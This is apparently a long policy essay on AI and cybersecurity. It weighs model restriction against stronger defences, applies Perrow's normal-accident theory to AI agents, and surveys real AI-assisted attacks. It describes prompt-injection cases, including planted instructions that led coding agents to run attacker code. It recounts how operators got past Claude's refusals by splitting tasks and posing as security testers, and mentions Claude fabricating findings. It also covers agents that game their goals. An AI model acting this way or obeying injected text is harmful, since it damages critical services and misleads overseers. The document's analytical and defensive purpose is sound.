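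Narayanan and Kapoor answer that limiting access would gain only a few months, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by no more than that. They accept that a short delay can help if defenders use it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), they admit that they underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions with their own agents. They now find it plausible that AI will give attackers the advantage, and call for urgent action. They still expect warnings before a disaster, since the misbehaving agents of 2026 attracted enormous attention but did little serious damage. This is less reassuring for biological attacks, because the first successful one could itself be the disaster.

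Strengthening defences is also politically difficult, as its proponents acknowledge. It takes money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies, and the United States government has a poor record at this. A plan that depends on thousands of utilities and hospitals is not obviously more realistic than one that depends on a handful of AI companies.

### What would refute it

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI's ability to find software flaws would be counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes", meaning the balance between what attackers and defenders gain from the same technology. Their view would be wrong about software if attackers kept doing more damage even after hospitals and utilities had the same models, and the money and staff to use them. One bad year would not be enough to show this, because Narayanan and Kapoor already expect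 a rough transition, but they do not say how many bad years would be enough.

The evidence so far does not settle whether defenders can adapt in time. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* points out that experts have predicted a digital catastrophe since at least 2010 and none has come. But for most of that period, AI models could not hack well. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*, James Lindsay described in December 2026 a series of outages at airlines, banks and Microsoft, apparently caused by the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. By some measures, ransomware attacks had fallen in recent months. Defenders seem to be adapting, though with some disruption. But Lindsay warns that many smaller organisations may not fix their flaws until it is too late.

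A single biological attack might be enough to undermine the case for strengthening defences instead of restricting models. If a small group used a model to make a contagious pathogen without ordering anything a supplier could have refused, better screening would not have stopped them. Defenders would then have to contain the outbreak, and if they could not, restricting the model would have been the only chance to prevent the deaths.

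## The case that insecure AI systems are the greater danger

Some critics worry more about the AI that hospitals, utilities and government offices install for themselves than about what attackers can do with AI, which is the main worry both of people who want to restrict powerful models and of people who would rather strengthen defences. They expect these installed systems to do more harm than criminals with better tools, particularly once a service can no longer run without its AI. In the water utility example, the person who sent the invoice needed no AI, because the utility had installed a system that was easy to mislead.

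### Why some accidents are normal

Part of this view goes back to *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, which starts from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it only showed whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was small, and nobody had expected the combination. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he concluded that certain systems will have them however well people run those systems.

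He thought a system was prone to these accidents if it had both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. On an assembly line, by contrast, everyone knows which stations will run out of work if one stops. Coupling is tight when each step follows quickly from the last, with no slack for people to stop, think or find a substitute. A university is loosely coupled, since a class can usually wait a week if the lecturer is ill.

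An organisation can cope with either complex interaction or tight coupling alone. The first requires staff on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while the second requires everyone to follow a fixed procedure immediately. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well, so he did not expect better management to solve the problem.

### An agent in an ambulance control room

A hypothetical ambulance service uses an AI agent to read transcripts of emergency calls, rank them and send crews. The agent also reads notices from hospitals. One hospital writes that its scanner has broken and that stroke patients should go elsewhere. The agent applies the instruction to all patients and sends every ambulance to a second hospital, where the crews queue for an hour. Because queueing crews count as busy, the agent borrows ambulances from the next county, and a man there with a heart attack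 waits 40 minutes.

The interaction is complex because a broken scanner delayed a patient in a county that the notice didn't mention. Nobody designed that connection, and the screens in the control room show only a busy night. An agent is more likely than ordinary software to cause such surprises, because any sentence it reads can change what it does, and its designers cannot list every sentence in advance. The service is also tightly coupled, because emergency calls cannot wait and there are few spare crews. If the service has let its experienced dispatchers go, nobody can take over by hand either.

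Perrow was writing about accidents, but anyone who wanted to cause this one could do it by sending a false notice about a scanner.

### Installation before assurance

In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that US critical infrastructure is coming to rely on AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. In Britain, almost every National Health Service organisation has AI somewhere, perhaps drafting clinical notes or in a trial that someone is running quietly, according to Health Tech World's *Patient safety is the missing piece in the AI conversation* (2026).

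Many of these systems lack assurance, which is evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular job. This is the main complaint of Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) traces assurance to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then on nuclear power. Starr held that engineers should estimate a risk but, in a democracy, let others decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The builders then have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system stays within the limit in its intended setting.

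Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of using the term "safety case" for much vaguer claims that include no numbers, such as that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe". They also think general tests of a model's abilities provide little evidence about a particular use; similarly, no regulator certifies vehicles in general. Their paper is mostly about military systems, but they expect the same loose standards to spread to civilian infrastructure.

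The traditional standard is demanding. Engineers rate protective functions on four safety integrity levels. A function at level 1 may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at level 4 no more than 0.01%. To be 95% sure that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 times, the minimum for level 3, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. For level 4 they would need about 30,000, and they might have to start again whenever the supplier changed the model. Even then they would know little about attacks. If one message in a million misleads the agent, random trials will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time.

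The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, which argues for faster adoption, reports that many American companies and government agencies are delaying their use of AI agents because agents are hard to control. But managers may not know what their staff already use. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) describes how researchers at an Israeli start-up searched the websites of defence contractors and large companies and found 120 files written for AI models that pointed to unregistered software packages or web addresses. The researchers registered a few of the names and put up packages that sent them a signal when a machine ran them. Coding agents installed the packages, and within an hour the researchers received a signal from one of America's 500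 largest companies, followed by a few dozen more.

### A flaw that updates may never fix

Vendors can patch most software flaws one at a time, but the critics think language models have a flaw that no patch will remove. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), warns about prompt injection, the kind of attack that the planted invoice used. He considers an agent dangerous when it combines three features, all of which the water utility's assistant had: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and the ability to send information out.

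Schneier writes in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." He and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan argue that treating all input alike makes a model both useful and exploitable. Evron, in *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?*, summarizes their view as being that designers can have only two of speed, intelligence and security.

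In *Double Agents*, published by the AI Now Institute in July 2026, Khlaaf and her colleague Boyan Milanov tested this on agents doing defensive work. They asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to check open-source code for security problems, after planting instructions in the material. The agents ran the attacker's program on the user's own machine. The attack works when an agent is in a mode that lets it approve its own commands (The Hacker News, 2026). Asking the user first might prevent it, but AI Now expects hurried staff to approve such requests out of habit. Anthropic seems less worried. Willison noted that the company had made Claude Code's automatic mode the default on several plans, which he took as a sign of real confidence.

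The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that operators isolate their agents, give them as little access as possible and watch for odd behaviour. These measures do not require a perfect model, and they probably work well for an agent with a narrow job. They are harder to apply in the ambulance service, because an agent that could not read hospital notices or send crews would be safe but useless. The critics would have to drop this part of their case if developers found a design that kept instructions separate from data even under sustained attack.

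In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), Schneier ranks attacks on AI systems below people hacking with AI and below AI systems that hack on their own, meaning they reach a goal in a way nobody wanted. For example, one researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. An agent told to shorten ambulance response times might downgrade the calls that ambulances could not reach quickly. Schneier therefore agrees that an institution's own AI can do serious harm, but he worries less about outsiders misleading it.

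### Who pays when the system fails

Schneier (2026), in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, writes that whether AI supports or weakens people's control over their lives depends mostly on the economic system around it. The critics worry that buyers keep the savings from AI while other people suffer most of the losses. For example, using invented figures, an ambulance service might save $2 million a year by replacing dispatchers with an AI agent, with a one in ten chance each year of a breakdown costing $50 million. If patients and neighbouring services bear all but $5 million of that, the expected cost to the ambulance service is only $500,000 a year, so it will buy the agent even though the total expected cost is $5 million a year.

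Buyers may also know little about the risk. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents in which only five had published security incidents or concerns, and two of those had documented prompt injection weaknesses. The index's lead author, Leon Staufer, said many developers report on the underlying model but disclose little or nothing about the agent they build on it. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent checks of safety claims, incident reporting and liability among the gaps in regulation.

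Public services do face some pressure to be careful, because coroners and voters ask questions after deaths. But by then, the service has usually signed the contract and its dispatchers have left for other jobs.

### Competition for attention

Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that talk of speculative catastrophes and an arms race with China has helped AI companies to get untested systems adopted and to set their own safety standards. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci complained more mildly, in a speech reported by Futurism, that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction" instead of more immediate harms.

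The weakest part of the critics' case is the claim that catastrophic risks distract the public from insecure systems. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) replies to people who think companies invented those risks for that purpose. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. That is good evidence against a plot. Sincere fears can still distract people, but they don't have to. The Commons committee, for example, discusses both agents that have already got into government systems and the risks from more advanced models.

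### Compared with tired staff and old software

Ambulance services make mistakes without AI too. Dispatchers get tired on night shifts, and their software may have flaws that nobody has patched for years. If an AI agent makes fewer mistakes, more people will die if the service keeps it out. This is probably the best objection to the critics' view. It raises the marginal-risk question again, this time about the AI that a service installs.

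Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard for safety-critical systems, because AI fails in ways that are unlike human failures and hard to predict. Suppose a dispatch service handles 1,000 calls a day and its dispatchers get ten of them wrong. Those mistakes are scattered among different people, and colleagues catch some of them. An AI agent that averaged five mistakes a day would look twice as safe, even if it worked perfectly for 199 days and then got all 1,000 calls wrong on the 200th. No service has enough spare crews to handle that many mistakes in one day, and an attacker might be able to choose when they happen.

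This is a good reason not to rely on averages, but the comparison with people is still relevant. If records from real services showed that an agent's mistakes were as scattered as the dispatchers' and half as common, it would be hard to justify keeping the agent out. Such records will be hard to get without incident reporting. In the meantime, a service could keep its dispatchers and let the agent make suggestions, although that would save less money and tired dispatchers might accept whatever it suggested.

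### Keeping AI out of critical services

How strict the rules should be depends partly on how severe the failures could be. The Delphi panel rated overreliance among the less severe risks, and people can switch off an ambulance agent but not a pandemic. The claim that insecure systems are the greater danger therefore depends on how many of them are in use. If thousands of institutions install agents built on a few models, small failures will be frequent, and one shared flaw could cause a very large failure.

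The critics agree with supporters of restriction that society cannot adapt to everything in time and that governments should sometimes impose bans. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to control who can obtain a powerful model, while AI Now is more concerned with where anyone deploys one. Limits on access would not have prevented the scanner mistake. They could make matters worse if "trusted" hospitals and utilities received the newest models first and connected them to all their systems.

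The critics have more in common with Narayanan and Kapoor, who also have little confidence in refusal training and favour least privilege, but the two sides disagree about using AI for defence. AI Now advises against any use of agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure, which would rule out much of the AI-assisted security testing that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A hospital that took this advice would leave some flaws for attackers to find with the same tools. It could instead run an agent on an isolated copy of its software and have engineers check the results. AI Now would probably still object, because it also warns against using an agent's output in security decisions, but testing this way seems less risky than leaving the flaws in place.

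Perrow would have abandoned nuclear power and restricted genetic engineering, but he thought air travel and chemical plants needed only modest improvements. By the same reasoning, a library could use an agent to recommend books, while an ambulance service would have to show that it could manage without its agent on a busy night.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic than Perrow. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people had avoided disasters for long periods despite the conditions he described. But those workers train constantly on equipment they know well, and it is hard to see how dispatchers could gain similar experience with a model that its supplier replaces every few months.

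## What AI agents do in real cyberattacks

Disagreements about restricting models, strengthening defences and keeping agents out of critical services depend partly on what attackers can already do with AI. If AI lets criminals do things they couldn't do before, governments have more reason to stop them from getting the strongest models. If it only speeds up familiar attacks, existing precautions should still work, provided organisations take them in time. Much evidence has appeared since late 2025, but most of it comes from companies that sell AI or security products, or from government agencies that rarely publish numbers.

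### The stages of an intrusion

AI agents now take part in all four stages of a typical intrusion: scouting, entry, spreading through the network, and theft or disruption. Security agencies call the software that directs these agents an agentic offensive framework. It takes a goal written in ordinary language, divides it into tasks, and gives the agents hacking tools to carry them out.

During scouting, the agent lists the victim's machines that can be reached from the internet and works out what software they run. This is tedious, and a human attacker may stop after the main website and a few other obvious places, but an agent can check them all. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), one popular framework, ARTEX, is especially good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals and apps built for employees.

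To get in, the agent checks what it has found against known flaws, tries leaked or default passwords, and looks for insecure settings. Attackers have long had automatic scanners, but those run a fixed list of tests. An agent can use the error message from one failed attempt to choose the next, as a person would.

The first machine an agent breaks into is rarely the attacker's target. The agent searches it for stored passwords and keys, tries them on other machines, and repeats this until it reaches an account with broad privileges. The FBI found that ARTEX had listed more than 110,000 entries in a directory of users and computers. The FBI also recorded attempts to move on to the servers that control a whole network, but ordinary security software blocked those attempts.

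In the last stage, the agent copies files and picks out the valuable ones, which would otherwise take a person a lot of reading. An attacker who wanted a ransom would also lock the files.

People still choose the goal of an attack and usually its victims, but how much else they decide varies. The best-documented case is a 2025 spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude.

### The campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025

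Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and estimated that its model Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

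Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The operators avoided a refusal by splitting the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless, and by claiming to work for security firms testing defences. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example works the same way.

In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing and testing an exploit, and using it to get in. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. Stealing a database took Claude two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes. People supplied at most about a seventh of the working time in these two sequences, but they made the important decisions, such as whether to break in, whether to use stolen passwords on other systems, and what to take.

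The group also needed people to check Claude's work, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered such fabrications an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80% to 90% figure seems to leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says people built the framework and calls that the hardest part of the system. He also says the operation was "not fully automatic" and estimates that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

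Several security specialists doubted that the campaign was as important as Anthropic suggested. Kevin Beaumont complained that the company had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations could use to check whether the group had attacked them. He added that the techniques were all standard and that existing products could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gave the company credit for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated.

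Others questioned Anthropic's motives. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the affair "a marketing stunt". The Stack reported that the computer scientist Yann LeCun accused the company of scaring people so that open models would be "regulated out of existence". Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, was puzzled by the attackers' choice of model. She told CyberScoop that she would expect a Chinese state group to use a private model, since an American company was likely to notice its activity, and she suspected that the group wanted to be seen.

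The critics are right that the techniques were ordinary, and Anthropic writes that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. But if Klein's estimate is roughly correct, a few operators did the work of ten, which matters even if every step was familiar. A company seeking good publicity might also have preferred a story in which its safeguards held. Easterly's objection is harder to answer. Without logs, nobody outside Anthropic can check the 80% to 90% figure or compare the result with what the group could have done with ordinary scripts.

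### From a custom framework to a free download

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, stated that AI was not yet known to have run a real attack from start to finish. In a test soon afterwards by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model completed a full attack sequence in three of ten attempts, according to the security company Airbus Protect (2026). If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. However, a real defender might notice the first few failures, which would make later attempts harder.

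The first publicly documented case of criminals using AI to build a zero-day exploit came in May 2026. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes the flaw as a mistaken assumption about trust in a popular administration tool, which let an intruder get past the second login check. Traditional automated tools often miss this kind of mistake because the program runs exactly as written, without crashing or behaving oddly. Google thinks it may have prevented mass exploitation by finding the flaw in time.

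In June Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts it had banned. A collection that large can give a broader picture than one campaign, but it can only include people who used Anthropic's models and got caught. This is a serious limitation, because many attackers use other companies' models. The FBI reports that Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, were the most common on the ARTEX systems that investigators have examined. The FBI saw no sign that these models refused to help once the user described the job as a penetration test, which is a break-in authorised by a system's owner to find its weaknesses.

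A developer released ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security tests. It has no AI model of its own and can use almost any model the operator chooses. By August, criminals and state-sponsored groups were misusing it. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes the developer as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The developer denied responsibility for the crimes and took the code down on 8 October, but by then other people had copied it and a commercial version existed. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet. This count is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because some of the panels may belong to legitimate testers and other panels are probably hidden behind firewalls.

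The FBI links ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In another case, attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service and gained access to the accounts of more than 2,250 other organisations. In some intrusions, attackers gained access to an account with special privileges less than three hours after they first targeted the victim.

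Klein had said building the framework was the hardest part of the 2025 campaign. Less than a year later, people who could never have built such a framework could download one. This may be a bigger change than any improvement in the models over the same period, and it would have happened even if Anthropic's safeguards had been perfect.

### Patches turned into exploits

Google's threat researchers wrote in September 2026 that they had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Two months later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that they now had. The system was a framework called exploit_agent, which they found on a server its operator had left exposed.

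According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), an AI framework compared a popular web application's code before and after each patch its makers announced. The changed lines show roughly where the flaw was, which leaves much less code to search. A language model then drafted an exploit, and the framework ran it without waiting for approval. Google's researchers think attackers may find this more efficient than looking for zero-days.

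The server also held data from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Some of that data may have been stolen with ordinary password-guessing scripts, which were also on the server. Riley does not say how many of the automatic exploits worked. "No human in the loop" describes only the steps from patch to attack, since a person had set up the framework and supplied it with models.

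Other cases suggest that attacks using AI really are fast. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, defenders had used language models to produce working exploits. Within four days, another group had begun a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. The monitoring company GreyNoise believes this group used language models to build its exploits. In one of those organisations, the intruders went from first gaining access to controlling the whole Windows network within minutes.

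*The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents Google's findings alongside the company's own AI defence product, so Google too has a commercial interest. That is a reason to be careful with the word "era", but exploit_agent is a specific piece of software, and Google's researchers had reported the absence of such a system only two months earlier.

### Autumn 2026

The intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned on 22 June that advanced AI would probably increase the risk from cyberattacks over the coming months (Mishcon de Reya, *Five Eyes on AIs*, 2026). By the end of November, several governments had described attacks of this kind on their own territory.

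Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These weaknesses included passwords left in published code and services that required no password. Some attacks took websites and other online services offline temporarily, and others gave intruders access they could use later. The NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. It did not quantify the rise, and some of the increase may come from investigators learning to recognise the frameworks.

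Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded, without causing major disruption. The agency has not named the victims, and nobody knows who the attackers were or whether the cases are connected. An advisory two days earlier had described every known attack as successful, and the agency did not explain the change.

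The success rate of four out of five should not be applied elsewhere, because the victims included small and medium-sized companies that came forward voluntarily. A company that finds an intruder in its systems has good reason to call the authorities, but one whose firewall blocked an agent may never know. If agents had tried 400 Swiss organisations and got into four, the agency could have received the same reports.

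Italy's national response team described mass campaigns in which agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours, changing their methods within seconds. It warned that each action can look like normal traffic, but the NCSC considers today's frameworks noisy and fairly easy to detect. Both can be right, because a single request may look ordinary even when thousands in a few minutes do not. Attackers could slow their agents down to avoid notice, but would lose some of the advantage of using them.

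The most prominent victim was the European Commission, which detected an attack on 22 October. The Commission confirmed in November that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but declined to name it. POLITICO reported that the tool was ARTEX. A Commission spokesperson would not say who was responsible, how large the attack was or whether it had ended (Xinhua, *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October*, 2026). Payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services were reportedly disrupted for more than ten days (Martin, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, 2026). The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, so it is unclear how much of this disruption the attackers caused directly. Investigators found no evidence of a breach affecting staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand.

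In the United States, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) mentions "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, again without a count. CISA agrees with the NCSC that the frameworks add speed and scale but leave attackers' techniques unchanged. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) went a little further, describing a broader shift towards "largely automated" attacks. Both agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including the cheap models that ARTEX usually runs on.

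These accounts overlap because the agencies cite one another's work and mostly describe the same few frameworks. They are good evidence that attackers in many countries now use agents, but they don't show how many attacks would have failed or never happened without agents.

### Water, power and refrigeration

There is little evidence so far that agents have disrupted physical services such as water and electricity. In the Monterrey intrusion, the AI found an interface to the control system but failed to log in. In Switzerland, agents got into the computers of two critical infrastructure operators, a category that includes drinking water, electricity and telecommunications. Nobody has reported that an agent altered a physical process in either country.

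A campaign in July 2026 targeted more than 100 US water systems. Its size alone is not evidence of AI, because an ordinary script can try the same default password on hundreds of controllers in one night. To show that AI was involved, investigators would need something like the material recovered after the Monterrey attack, which let them see what the attacker had asked the models to do. Attackers have also targeted supermarket refrigeration without AI. If freezers or pumps fail in a future attack, investigators won't be able to tell from the damage whether an agent was involved.

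Tests can fill some of the gap. Frenos, a security vendor with a commercial interest in customers taking the threat seriously, has tested ten models on planning attacks against industrial systems. But a good plan can still fail when the equipment doesn't match its documentation, or when an engineer notices a pump behaving strangely and switches to manual control. A test would be more convincing if the agent also carried out its plan on a full-size copy of a plant, with operators on duty.

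In November the NCSC told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and judged China the best equipped to carry one out (The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026). AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) adds that such attacks could include AI-powered ransomware. The NCSC had made a narrower forecast in June, when it thought it likely that attackers would use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale (RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). British intelligence analysts use "likely" to mean a probability of 55% to 75%.

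This forecast is less dramatic than the headlines suggest. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC dealt with 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the first five months of 2026. At that rate there would be 960 in two years, and it would be surprising if attackers used AI in none of them. Something similar has already happened in Switzerland. A break-in at a utility's office would fulfil the forecast even if it didn't interrupt the supply of water or power. Whether an attack will interrupt that supply is more important.

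Hostile states carried out three quarters of the attacks on British critical infrastructure over the past year. They already have skilled hackers, so AI mostly lets them reach more targets with the same staff. AI may make the most difference in the remaining quarter, because it could put industrial targets within reach of groups that have never had anyone who understood equipment such as pump controllers.

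### Old weaknesses and a "step change"

On 24 November the NCSC stressed that agents had exploited nothing new. A week later it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two posts are compatible because the first describes past attacks, many of them run on cheap open models, while the second is about the progress of the most advanced models, which most attackers do not yet use. If open models continue to catch up within months, attackers will soon have abilities like those the second post describes, and the autumn's incidents will be a poor guide to what they can do.

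Even with today's models, the increase in the speed of attacks is an important change. Suppose a company's security staff need four hours to notice an intrusion and shut it out. They will stop an attack that takes two days but not one that takes three hours, even if both use the same techniques. The FBI now advises organisations to let software cut off compromised accounts and machines automatically and have people review the decision afterwards, which suggests that it considers faster attacks a serious problem.

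Agents could also increase the number of victims by letting attackers examine more organisations. A team that can examine 20 organisations a month, 5% of which have left a serious flaw open, will break into one. With agents, it might examine 2,000 and break into 100. All 100 could have prevented the attack with an old precaution, as the NCSC would point out, but 99 of them had previously been safe because nobody had time to examine them.

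The effect of an AI agent also depends on the attacker's skill. ARTEX saves experts time on work they could already do. The FBI says it lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on many targets at once, which is a new ability for them. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with AI than with the best other means they have. The NCSC says that the frameworks give a typical attacker no new capability, but also that they contribute to "an uplift in capability". These statements are consistent only if the second refers to speed, thoroughness and cost.

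In two cases, AI did more than speed things up. The zero-day that Google reported in May was a previously undisclosed flaw, and exploit_agent could turn a patch into an attack without human help. A skilled human could have done either job, but there are few such people, and most of them have better-paid and safer work. The evidence suggests that AI has not yet given the best attackers new techniques, but has enabled more attackers to do things that only good ones could do before. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems, so it is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

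The most useful new records would separate victims that had installed their patches and protected their logins from victims that had not. This could help show whether agents are only finding neglected systems faster or also getting into well-protected ones. Suppose intruders used to break into 1% of careful organisations and 10% of neglectful ones each year. If the figures became 1% and 40%, agents would be finding neglected systems faster, and the NCSC's advice would still be enough for those who followed it. If they became 5% and 40%, careful organisations would be losing protection too. Some of that loss could still be due to speed, for example if exploits appeared before careful organisations had time to patch, so investigators would also have to record how each intruder got in and how old the flaw was.

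Researchers could measure uplift more directly with a randomized trial in which beginners attack the same practice network, half using an agentic framework and half using the best ordinary tools. A second trial with experts would show whether the frameworks help them do anything new. For real attacks, agencies could publish logs from captured servers, removing victims' names but including failed attempts and every human intervention. Easterly asked for much of this in 2025. For water and power, the logs would have to show an agent getting from an office computer to the control equipment and changing how that equipment runs without an engineer's direction.

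## Whether AI-found software flaws help attackers or defenders more

Attackers and defenders can run the same AI model on the same code, and both will find flaws they used to miss. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded that when both sides try harder at once, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. A better search tool has much the same effect as extra effort, so their result also applies to AI.

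### Why the advantage changes sides

One of their examples is the German invasion of France in 1940. German forces went around the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications that France had not extended along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have closed the gap, leaving the extra German troops with fewer weak points to attack.

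Suppose a program has V flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find any given flaw with probability p. Attackers get a zero-day when they find a flaw that defenders missed, so they can expect to hold V·p·(1 − p) zero-days. This is a simplified form of Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula. With 100 flaws, attackers hold on average 9 zero-days if each side finds 10% of the flaws, 25 if each finds half, and 9 again if each finds 90%. At 10%, attackers find few flaws but defenders miss most of them, whereas at 90%, attackers find many more but defenders already know about 90% of them.

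The formula may be too pessimistic because it assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both used a model that found the same 50 flaws, the attackers would have no zero-days instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might find the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which would favour defenders.

They also assume that no new flaws appear. If programmers add 90 flaws a year while defenders remove 90, the total does not fall, and attackers can search the new code too. Finally, they assume that each hour of searching finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. The last flaws are probably harder to find, so defenders may have to wait longer for their gains than attackers did.

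Another difficulty is that the formula treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. But a published patch also tells attackers where the flaw was, and they can use it against every machine that lacks the patch. If vendors publish everything they fix, attackers can use any flaw that either side has found against a machine that nobody updates. For such a machine, better search tools only make things worse:

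| Share of 100 flaws that each side finds | Flaws attackers can use on a fully updated machine | Flaws attackers can use on a machine nobody updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 19 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 90% | 9 | 99 |

Plenty of important equipment belongs in the last column. In October 2026 attackers turned up the temperature in French supermarket refrigerators and thawed the food. The refrigeration systems used old technology that no longer received updates, and their owners had connected them directly to the internet with default passwords, according to ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026). The attackers didn't need AI, and even a defender with the best AI model would have had to replace the equipment or disconnect it from the internet.

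Defenders can improve before attackers do, though, which is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. If defenders can find 50 of the 100 flaws and attackers can find only 10, the attackers hold about five zero-days. Once attackers can also find 50, they will hold about 25 if defenders are still at 50, but only five if defenders have reached 90 by then. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that Britain's AI Security Institute estimates open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months. A restricted release therefore gives defenders a lead of perhaps half a year.

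### What AI has found so far

The largest public test came in October 2026 and involved PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several flaws in PHP in 2024, but these went unfixed because nobody could work out how to exploit them. In 2026 a team at Calif, a security company, used AI to build working exploits. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role. Two flaws, which the researchers named PHP2Shell, had been in PHP for more than a decade and could let a stranger take control of a web server without a password.

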